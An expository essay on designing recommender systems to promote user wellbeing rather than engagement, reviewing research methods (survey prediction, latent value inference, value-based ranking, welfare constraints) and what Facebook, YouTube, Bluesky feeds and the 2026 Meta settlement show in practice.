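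The assumption also obscures every case in which a person's considered preferences might be mistaken. The man who counts blades of grass acts on a considered preference, so a feed showing lawns could give him long sessions and high utility in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The dating-app user would value each message from the fake admirer on reflection as well as on impulse. Carroll and colleagues compare several sets of preferences but leave open which, if any, reflects what is good for the person.

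If wellbeing has several dimensions, a designer has to combine them before v has a value. Suppose an item in the original feed is worth 2 for enjoyment but only 0.5 for learning, and the alternative is worth 1 on either measure. With q = 0.8 and p = 0, the expected utility of a session is 5 if only enjoyment counts and −2.5 if only learning does. The person watches the same five items in both cases, so the designer cannot tell from the session record which calculation to use.

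## Methods for building a wellbeing objective

Behavioural data can't show whether a session brought someone enjoyment, learning or neither, so a designer who wants to rank by wellbeing needs other information. The most direct way to get it is to ask users. Other methods rely less on what people say they want and more on assumptions about what is good for them or measurements of how they are doing.

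### Predicting survey answers

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies usually build a value into a recommender. Someone first identifies a concept, such as clickbait. The company then collects labelled examples from paid raters or users' survey answers, and trains a model to predict the labels. Finally, engineers use the predictions to train the recommender, to decide which changes to launch, or to move or remove individual items.

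For a survey term, the label is the user's answer to a question such as whether a post was worth their time. The table adds the predicted chance of a "yes", with a weight of 1, to the scores of the two posts from the earlier example.

| Post | Score from clicks and comments | P("worth my time") | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| A friend's news | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 |

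The friend's news now ranks first, and any weight above 0.6 on the survey term would have put it there. But these two survey predictions are unusually far apart. A model with little information about how someone will answer predicts close to the average for every post. If the predictions were 0.4 and 0.5, the weight would have to exceed 3 to change the order, and a weight that large would also give the model's errors more influence. A platform with a weak predictor could therefore add a survey term and hardly change anyone's feed.

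The theory of wellbeing behind the method depends on which question the platform asks users. "Was this worth your time?" lets users decide what matters, which suits preference-satisfaction theory. A question about mood suits hedonism, and "Did you learn something?" treats knowledge as an item on an objective list. A platform could ask all three and add a term for each to its objective, but it would then need a rule for aggregating them.

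A small change in what a platform asks its users, such as whether they feel better off instead of whether they enjoyed the recommendations, can favour a different algorithm. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommending what people actually want with recommending what they would ideally want. People were less likely to choose the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but they felt that their time was better spent and that they were better off. They were also more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A hedonist could still reasonably choose the question about enjoyment.

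Questions about single posts still don't detect when someone finds each of forty videos worth watching but regrets spending the evening on them. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they saw and did over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matched their goals. Some technology companies have used versions of this idea, known as the regret test. The answers should be more considered than those about single posts, but the platform can't tell from a low rating for a whole month which posts to show less often.

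### Inferring a hidden value from many behaviours

Few people answer surveys, but everyone who uses a platform leaves a record of behaviour. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats the value of a post to a user as a hidden variable to be inferred from this behaviour, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. The method needs an anchor, which is one behaviour whose meaning the designer already trusts. In the paper's study of Twitter's notifications about posts, the anchor was pressing a button labelled "See less often". The paper assumes that nobody presses it on a post they value.

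A simplified example shows how one anchor can give meaning to other behaviours. Suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of the posts they don't value. Among posts they reply to, they press it on only 0.2 per cent. Since 0.2 is a tenth of 2, about a tenth of the posts they reply to must be ones they don't value, which leaves a 90 per cent chance that a post with a reply is valued. As a formula:

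P(valued | reply) = 1 − P(button | reply) / P(button | not valued)

The formula is correct only if, among people who don't value a post, those who reply are as likely to press the button as those who don't. The equivalent assumption is plainly false for some behaviours, so Milli and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. In their network, value affects every behaviour except whether someone looked at the notifications tab. Clicking on a notification or opening it also affects the chance of pressing the button.

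They fitted the network to three days of notifications and used it to estimate the probability that a user valued a post given each behaviour, starting from 0.5. The estimate was 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply. When they left out the effect of clicking and opening on use of the button, a click appeared to lower the probability to 0.32. People often have to open a post to find out that they don't want it, so clicks wrongly counted as evidence of dislike in the simpler model.

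The network can also learn from combinations of behaviours. If someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the estimate was 0.91. If they were already in the app when they clicked on it, the estimate after a long stay was only 0.64, about the same as after a click alone, because they might have stayed anyway. The usual weighted sum can't make this distinction because it gives time in the app a single weight.

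However, the result for replies is doubtful. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked and reposted on X tended to express their own values, with average rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. The data on individual engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and people can value an argument with someone they disagree with. But a user who has just written an angry reply may see no need to press "See less often" as well. The network would then treat the missing press as evidence that the user valued the post.

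The method also depends on knowing how often people click on posts they value and on posts they don't, which no log contains. Milli and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. As they acknowledge, an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them whether or not users value the posts. The comparison can therefore reintroduce the confusion between clicks and value that the method was meant to remove.

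This is still a preference-based method, because the anchor records what people reject. A designer could define value differently by choosing another anchor, such as a button labelled "This helped me", without changing the mathematics. Such a button would miss effects that users don't notice, such as a gradual loss of sleep. Milli and colleagues checked whether the method ranked the behaviours in a sensible order, but not whether the inferred value matched survey answers or wellbeing. They recommend testing the measure against surveys, and revising it if more users complain or leave after the platform starts to optimise it.

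### Scoring the values that posts express

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the content of a post instead of people's reactions to it. It uses 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human motivation, including caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values tend to conflict.

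A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post with its images and links and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. Each user has 19 sliders, which set a weight for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The score of post i is:

score(i) = w₁vᵢ₁ + w₂vᵢ₂ + … + w₁₉vᵢ₁₉

Here w is the user's weight for a value and v is the model's rating of the post for that value. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about a volunteer, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, scores 5 − 1 = 4. A post about a promotion at work, rated 1 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores 1 − 3 = −2.

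To check the model's ratings, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. The model's ratings differed from the mean human rating by 0.95 points on average, while an individual rater's ratings differed from the mean of the other raters' by 1.07. The model is therefore about as good as a person at this task, but people disagree considerably about which values a post expresses.

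Two studies tested whether users could tell the difference in their own feeds. In the first, 141 Americans on X compared X's usual ranking with a ranking by one value that a questionnaire had shown was important to them. They picked out the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The rate was 89.7 per cent for caring and 62 per cent for freedom of action, but 47.1 per cent, no better than guessing, for avoiding upsetting other people. In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved more than one.

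These results show that people can perceive the sliders' effect, although this becomes hard when several values are involved. They don't show that anyone was better off or would choose to keep using such a feed, since each person took part in a single session.

Schwartz's theory describes what motivates people, including power and wealth, rather than what is good for them. When users set the weights, the method satisfies their preferences about which values to see. If a designer fixed the weights instead, the method would look more like an objective list. But a post can express a good without providing it, which is the method's main weakness as a way to promote wellbeing. For example, a moving story about friendship scores well for caring even if its reader has no close friends.

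The rating scale also doesn't distinguish posts that attack a value from posts that are unrelated to it. A post that attacks tolerance and a photo of a sandwich both get a 0 for tolerance, so someone who sets the tolerance slider to 1 can't make the attack rank below the photo. Allowing negative ratings would fix this. The method's practical advantage is that it can score a post as soon as it appears, because it doesn't need data on how people reacted.

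### Comparing a recommendation with the alternative

A post that someone values, and that expresses values they care about, can still take up time they would have spent better. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* makes this comparison explicit for suggestions about where to go. It defines the net utility of an outing as:

U = V − C + ε

V is the benefit of the activity, C is the time and money it takes to get there, and ε covers everything the system can't observe. The paper proposes two tests that a recommendation might have to pass before the system shows it.

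One test requires a high enough probability that U is at least zero. If the unobserved part of U follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this probability is Φ((V − C)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For example, if σ = 2, a restaurant across town with V = 9 and C = 8 has a 69 per cent chance of being worth the trip, and a nearby café with V = 5 and C = 2 has a 93 per cent chance. A system that ranks by V alone would suggest the restaurant, but a threshold of 80 per cent would leave only the café.

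The other test limits expected regret, which the paper describes as the loss compared with what the person would have chosen unaided. However, the paper's formula compares the recommendation with the best option in the city. Suppose someone would have gone to a café worth 3, the system could suggest a gallery worth 6, and the best place in the city is worth 10. The gallery is better than the café, but its regret under the formula is 4, so a system with a limit of 2 would not suggest it.

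Being too strict about which suggestions to make leaves people worse off, because they fall back on their own choices when the system makes no suggestion. Suppose those choices are worth 2 on average. If the system always makes a suggestion and the average one is worth 3, people get 3. If it makes only the best 60 per cent of its suggestions, worth 5 on average, they get 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. If it makes only the best 20 per cent, worth 6 on average, they get 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.

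The paper tests both rules on 250 simulated travellers in an imaginary city. The recommenders learn from 59 days of feedback, and the results come from day 60.

| Recommender | Average utility of a trip | Trips with negative utility | People worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| At least 60% chance of a worthwhile trip | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
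| Limit on regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender left almost as many people worse off as it helped (43.8 per cent). By these figures, the two tests close about half of the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of people's preferences, although the paper's text gives two-thirds. Even the recommender with perfect knowledge left more than a quarter of people worse off, partly because it ignored traffic and what people would have chosen for themselves.

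In this model V measures how well an activity matches a person's preferences, so the paper relies on a preference theory. The two tests do not require this theory, and a list theorist could replace V with another quantity. On a social feed, C would mostly be the value of the person's time. The platform has to know what people would otherwise do, as in the example of the lecture and the cat videos. It could pause recommendations for a random group and ask how they spent the time. The paper mentions ethical and commercial objections to withholding recommendations at scale, though platforms already withhold new features from comparison groups. A company that sells advertising may object more to the tests themselves, which made the system withhold a suggestion on 45 to 62 per cent of occasions in the simulation.

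### Tracking wellbeing and adjusting the system

The most direct approach is to measure people's wellbeing and change the recommender when the results are poor. Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) gave an early statement of this aim in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*. They wanted recommenders to become "eudaemonic" systems, after the Greek word for flourishing. Such a system would record how a person's wellbeing changed with the books, jobs, friends and places in their life, and use this to recommend what would suit them next. It would need data about a person's whole life, because a service that has data only on films can't suggest a better job.

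The most ambitious version of the system would meet people's needs before they felt them. Rodriguez and Watkins accept that people would then be choosing things they saw no need for, and would have to trust that the algorithm's recommendations were right for them. This would require a great deal of trust, because people would have no way to notice the system's mistakes.

Jonathan Stray proposed a more modest process in 2020. The operator identifies the community that its system affects and works with its members to choose a measure of wellbeing. It then uses this measure to judge its staff's work or to train the algorithm, and makes changes as results come in. For example, the residents who use a neighbourhood app might choose to measure whether they have someone nearby to ask for help. The company could give two randomly chosen groups different versions of the feed, ask everyone in them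 about this six months later, and keep the version whose users gave better answers.

This approach works with any theory of wellbeing that has a usable measure, and it evaluates a feed by its results. A post about friendship counts in the feed's favour only if people who see such posts end up with better friendships. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* goes further and proposes that the recommender itself maximise a long-term measure of collective wellbeing instead of the platform's own objectives. Either way, the company would need repeated surveys and comparison groups, and would have to wait for the results. Even then, it would not know from the results which posts to show.

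### Months of wellbeing and milliseconds of ranking

A high-level goal can't by itself determine which post to show to whom. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* makes this point about the goal of keeping users entertained, and the problem is worse for wellbeing. The ranker has to choose each post in milliseconds, but someone who reads 300 posts a day sees 27,000 in three months and might answer one wellbeing survey at the end. The credit problem is that a single survey score can't show which of those posts helped.

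A platform can avoid part of this problem by testing whole rankings instead of posts, but it can test only a few. Trying three values for each of five ranking weights, for example, makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Detecting the small WHO-5 improvement in the earlier example took about 9,800 people in each group, so testing every combination would take about 2.4 million completed surveys, and the posts and users would have changed by the time the results arrived.

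Another option is to find a surrogate, a quick measure that predicts the slow one. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper mainly about language models and AI agents, suggests measuring changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. It also suggests checking whether a system helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone. A cooking app could count how often people make a dish again without replaying the video. This would be a good sign for the user, but it would count as a lost view under an engagement objective.

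Strictly, all of a ranking's effect on long-term wellbeing has to pass through the surrogate, so correlation between the two is not enough. Suppose that in past data each extra point on a session rating went with half a point more on the WHO-5 six months later. A new ranking raises session ratings by 4 points, so the platform predicts a WHO-5 gain of 2 points. But the new ranking also keeps people up late, which lowers their WHO-5 scores by 3 points without affecting how they rate their sessions. Their WHO-5 scores end up 1 point lower, even though their session ratings rose. The platform therefore has to keep running some long experiments to check that the surrogate still predicts long-term wellbeing, particularly after it starts optimising for the surrogate.

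Constraints ask less of the data. Instead of maximising wellbeing, the platform can maximise its usual objective on condition that a wellbeing measure stays above a floor. It can enforce the floor through a weight that it adjusts slowly:

new weight = old weight + η × (floor − measured wellbeing)

Here η controls how quickly the weight changes. If the weight on "worth my time" is 0.5, the floor is 60, this month's average WHO-5 score is 58 and η = 0.1, the weight rises to 0.7. This reverses the order of the two posts in the earlier table. At a weight of 0.5 the angry post leads by 0.90 to 0.85, and at 0.7 the friend's news leads by 0.99 to 0.94. The ranker works in milliseconds using the current weight, which is corrected after each monthly survey.

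Under this arrangement, if the survey term has no effect on wellbeing, its weight will keep rising and nothing will improve. Wellbeing also changes for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as a long winter, so the platform should compare its users with a group whose feed stays the same. A floor also protects people from the worst results without aiming for good ones. Laukkonen and colleagues criticise AI safety in general for this, since a system can satisfy every prohibition and still do little for anyone. But they recognise that people agree more easily on which harms to prevent than on how to define flourishing, which is a good reason for a platform to begin with constraints.

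### Who chooses the dimensions and weights

Each of these methods requires someone, usually the company's own staff, to choose a question, an anchor, a list of values or an outcome. Stray and colleagues object that staff notice the problems that affect them and their social circles, and build in their own moral views. Outside experts in wellbeing would know more about how to measure it and what tends to improve it, but they disagree about the weights too.

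Letting each user decide avoids imposing one group's view on everybody. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance a person has consented to from goals someone else has set for them, and want users to remain free to choose a system that simply follows instructions. But users then have to choose the settings themselves, and they may not know how. In the slider study, some people who could move all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while others who could move only a few found it hard to leave values out. People's settings also correlated only moderately with their answers to the values questionnaire (0.39 on average), so a platform would build different feeds depending on which it used.

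Users can also choose feeds that harm others or cut themselves off from opposing views. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limits based on the whole population, so that no one could reduce a value far below the level most people see. Such limits would need a justification that doesn't come from the individual user.

A wellbeing objective could come from the people it affects, acting together. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food-delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The service then used these models to vote on their behalf by the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it (with four options, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points). This rule tends to favour options that many people find acceptable over ones that a few people love. The service's designers reported that the new algorithm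 distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer.

*Full-Stack Alignment* describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a process that tries to find the reasons behind people's votes. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response. Someone who started with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might, on reflection, care whether the girl could talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. Their judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values the group considers wisest.

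In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging, especially on such a divisive subject, but people can accept a procedure as fair and still be wrong about what is good for them. The participants were discussing what a chatbot should say in one case, whereas a feed would need values for millions of posts. Someone would also still have to turn the winning values into weights.

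It may be best to divide the work. A representative group could choose the dimensions and set limits on the weights, users could choose their own weights within those limits, and experts could estimate how different feeds affect each dimension. People would still disagree, but they would know who was responsible for each decision.

### The case against one fixed target

Even a well-chosen objective may not stay suitable. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that what helps people flourish differs between children and adults, and between people in scarcity and people in abundance. Cultures also weigh the parts of a good life differently, and people's values change as they age and as the technology around them changes. They conclude that an AI system should treat its users as people who develop over time, and that communities should be able to adapt shared systems to their own values.

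A ranker has to use some score at any moment, so this is best understood as an argument for revising the score and allowing several versions of it. For example, a news app could give a teenager and a retired teacher different weights and ask each to review their weights every year.

But a target that follows people's changing values would also accept the woodworker's new taste for political videos. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests counting a new value as an improvement if, from the person's own point of view, it corrects an error or omission in the old one or resolves a conflict between two values. Someone who valued both honesty and tact, and found that they conflicted, might come to value respect for the other person and use it to decide when each is appropriate. The woodworker's new interest would pass only if he could say what his earlier life had been missing. A year of persuasive videos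 might also have taught him what to say, so the test is helpful but not decisive.

More broadly, the paper criticises how AI systems represent values. A list of preferences doesn't record why someone wants a thing, so an addiction and a commitment can look the same. Plain written instructions can be too vague. If a company tells a language model to rank posts "for the user's wellbeing", the model might favour exercise tips for one person and comforting jokes for another, and nobody could predict or check how it had interpreted the word.

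The paper's alternative is thick models of value, which set rules for what can count as a value, much as a grammar sets rules for sentences without deciding what anyone should say. One such rule admits only what people regard as part of living well and excludes what they want merely as a means. "More followers" would probably fail this test, and "being a good friend" would pass. A thick model would also record how values support one another, so that a system could apply them to a new case. According to the paper, the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

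The paper also argues that a good objective inside the ranker is not enough. A user wants meaningful connection, the recommender measures engagement, the company counts daily users and investors look at quarterly revenue. Some of what the user cared about is lost at each step, and the company may soon remove a survey term that lowers revenue. The paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for thousands of users at once and pays a service according to how much it has contributed to the users' lives, judged by their own values. The service would then have a financial reason to improve wellbeing, but also a reason to influence how it is measured. The two sides would also need to solve the credit problem before they could agree on a price.

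## What platforms have tried

In January 2018, Facebook gave wellbeing as a reason for a major change to its ranking. Journalists later obtained internal documents about the change, so outsiders can compare the company's announcement with its own researchers' findings. For most other attempts, the public has little more than the company's announcements, which outsiders have seldom been able to check.

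### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change to News Feed was meant to strengthen people's relationships and improve their wellbeing. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and other media is worse for people than interacting with one another, and he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. Mosseri (2018), who led the News Feed team, explained the method in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher, along with other posts from friends and family, which left less room for posts from publishers and businesses. The company's new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), targeted the relationships dimension of wellbeing.

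The company also had a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. The two motives didn't obviously conflict, since people who talk to their friends more might be better off and use Facebook more. But a rise in comments could serve the commercial aim without improving anyone's friendships.

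Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The table applies the points to two invented posts, before any multiplier.

| Response | Points each | Friend's wedding photo | Political argument |
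|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 likes = 100 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 reactions = 50 | 20 reactions = 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 3 comments = 90 | 15 comments = 450 |
| Total | | 240 | 570 |

The argument scores much higher than the photo, although far fewer people liked it. If all the responses to the photo came from friends and all the responses to the argument came from strangers, a friend's response would have to count about 2.4 times as much as a stranger's for the photo to score higher. Points depended on the type of response, not its content, so a comment insulting another commenter could earn as many points as one congratulating the couple.

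The change partly worked, by Facebook's own measures. In tests from August 2018, time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments declined more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users thought the quality of their feeds had gone down.

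According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about their general wellbeing in 2018 and found no difference between users with the new ranking and users who had gone without the changes for six months. If each group had 50,000 people, the survey had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. The new ranking is therefore unlikely to have substantially benefited the average user.

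The survey is weaker evidence that the change did no harm. If publishers responded to the new ranking by writing angrier posts, people in the comparison group would have seen those posts too, so the comparison would not have measured their effect.

Some evidence suggests that publishers did respond this way. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

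These people had their own reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed, for example, had just lost 13 per cent of its traffic. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began before Facebook's change and followed clashes over Catalan independence. Better evidence comes from Facebook's own data scientists, who concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

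Facebook had also given extra weight to its emoji reactions, including an angry face, since 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace how the company later revised these weights. The table shows how many likes each reaction counted for.

| Date | Love and sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
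| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the original weight applied to all five new reactions, so Facebook had not singled out anger. Users also clicked the angry face far less often than the like button, 429 million times a week compared with 63 billion, according to a 2020 document. Even at 5 points each, the angry reactions would have been worth only about 2.1 billion points, against 63 billion for likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

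When Facebook set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Staff had proposed reducing the weight more than a year earlier, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute.

Some of the other weights were easy to exploit. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but this had little effect on the few posts that scored as high as a billion, since the average post scored a few hundred.

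Facebook had introduced MSI to improve relationships, but by 2020 it was protecting the metric even when this did users some harm, much as Goodhart's law would predict. One term in the ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests suggested that reducing this term limited the spread of false content, and Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed a wider change. Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but Stepanov wrote in a memo about their meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

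Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook's ranking for those divisions, but it does not address the internal finding that the ranking rewarded angry posts.

### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. YouTube later began to ask users about particular videos and to use predictions of their answers in its ranking.

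Platforms have found it hard to get survey answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Cunningham and colleagues think this explains the options in one YouTube survey, which ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". A scale like this makes it easier to tell a decent video from an excellent one. By 2023 YouTube was also asking about the homepage as a whole, such as whether it had too many clickbait videos or too few new topics.

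All these questions are about satisfaction with videos or with YouTube. They measure stated preferences and don't target a particular dimension of wellbeing. Maya enjoys her evenings of pranks and pet videos, so she would probably rate YouTube highly whether or not she had any friends. The public accounts that Cunningham and colleagues collected come mostly from YouTube itself, and none of them describes how the surveys affected users' wellbeing.

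### Quality ratings, surveys and retention

Most of the platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop gave substantial weight to quality ratings, which are scores that don't depend on who is viewing the item. Paid raters, classifiers or simple rules score items for qualities such as informativeness or toxicity. Many participants had found that high-quality items get less engagement, but they generally believed that many kinds of quality rating improve long-term retention.

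Two experiments suggest that short tests can hide the long-term benefits of ranking for quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's. A company that relied on a test of a week or two would probably have made the wrong choice both times, even if it cared only about retention.

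Another sign of quality is engagement from people who usually disagree. In 2020 Facebook found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side, with less bullying and more respectful language. Favouring such items is called bridging-based ranking.

Five of the seven platforms were already using predicted survey answers. Multiple platforms had at least one prediction that correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) have since published some from Meta in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked people who had just seen a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, were better at predicting whether people came back the next day than engagement or answers about whether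 a video was worth their time. When a social media platform used predicted answers in its ranking, engagement and retention rose and people saw less low-quality content.

This is good evidence that asking people can pay off commercially. It doesn't show much about wellbeing, because someone who can't stop watching celebrity gossip could truthfully answer "very likely".

Platforms also use surveys to defend decisions. They can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Surveys may be less common elsewhere than at the workshop's seven platforms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, concludes that recommender systems' use of surveys is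 far from widespread.

Platforms have had much less success changing wellbeing itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Narrower measures respond better. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent, but general wellbeing did not change. A small average effect can still matter a lot to some people, since a 1 per cent change across all users might be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them. For example, diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

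Pinterest worked with the University of California, Berkeley and the Integrity Institute on a guide that includes advice on tuning for emotional wellbeing, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*.

### An objection from people who build recommenders

Some practitioners doubt that recommenders are clearly failing their users. Users would surely prefer their current recommendations to a random selection from the catalogue, but beyond that, nobody knows how to measure how well a recommender is aligned with its users' interests. Suppose people tell a film service that they want uplifting documentaries, but they mostly watch crime shows. If the service ranks by what they say they want and more of them cancel their subscriptions, it is unclear whether the ranking was worse for them or whether they are better off without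 the service. A subscription company also earns the same however much each person watches, so it has less reason than an advertising company to keep people watching.

The objection is right that a cancelled subscription is ambiguous. But a random selection is too low a standard, because someone who spends an evening on a video app gives up whatever else they would have done. A company could learn something about this by asking people who cancel how they now spend the time and whether they are glad they left.

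The fear of driving users away also seems exaggerated in general. The quality ratings at Facebook and YouTube reduced activity somewhat at first but increased it later. In the study of ideal preferences described earlier, people were less likely to choose the recommended items but more willing to pay for the service. A service could still lose subscribers if it gives stated preferences too much weight.

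### Controls and feeds that users choose

Platforms could avoid some of these difficulties by letting users correct the ranking themselves, but few users do. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes a 2020 workshop at which people who ran recommenders said that 1 or 2 per cent of users adjust a control. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people chose to hide like counts when they had to opt in, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

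Negative feedback can improve ranking for all users even when it is rare. Facebook users give negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. When the company used negative feedback to predict which posts people would dislike, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 per cent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

In October 2026 Facebook introduced controls that may be easier to use. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can now tell a chatbot in their own words what they want to see, and can add or remove topics from the interests the system has inferred. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post as interesting or not. Someone trying to give up celebrity gossip can therefore ask for less of it instead of relying on the system to interpret their pauses correctly. The controls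 serve stated preferences and do not target any particular dimension of wellbeing. Facebook promises that recommendations will respond in real time, but that would not show whether users are better off.

*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a feed available to users of the social network Bluesky. MySky scores each post for predicted engagement and constructiveness, and users set the balance between the two with sliders. Signs of reasoning, curiosity or compassion raise the constructiveness score, while scapegoating and moral outrage lower it. An angry post can still do well if it helps people understand those they disagree with. By the end of August 2026, more than 60,000 people were using the feed.

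MySky builds on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's experiment with alternative feeds. It aims to improve relations between groups, so the closest dimensions of wellbeing are relationships and understanding. But the constructiveness score rates posts rather than readers' wellbeing, and the number of users shows only that the feed attracts people. MySky lets users see more of the ranking than most platforms do, because it displays the settings and explains why each post appeared.

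### Courts and lawmakers

Governments have also begun to demand changes. On 18 August 2026, a trial began in Oakland, California, over claims that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers. Eight days later, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the total at roughly $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas.

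In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) reports that the judge has approved the $17 billion settlement, but that Meta will pay less than $13 billion of it unless Google and TikTok make similar changes and payments. Even the full amount, paid over ten years, would come to less than 1 per cent a year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Ortutay and Chan (2026) give as $201 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

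*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the settlement's main terms for users under 18. Unless a parent lifts the limits, teenagers can use Meta's platforms for only two hours a day, and not at all between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also hide the number of likes, ban filters that imitate cosmetic procedures and offer a feed without personalised ranking. An independent auditor will oversee compliance.

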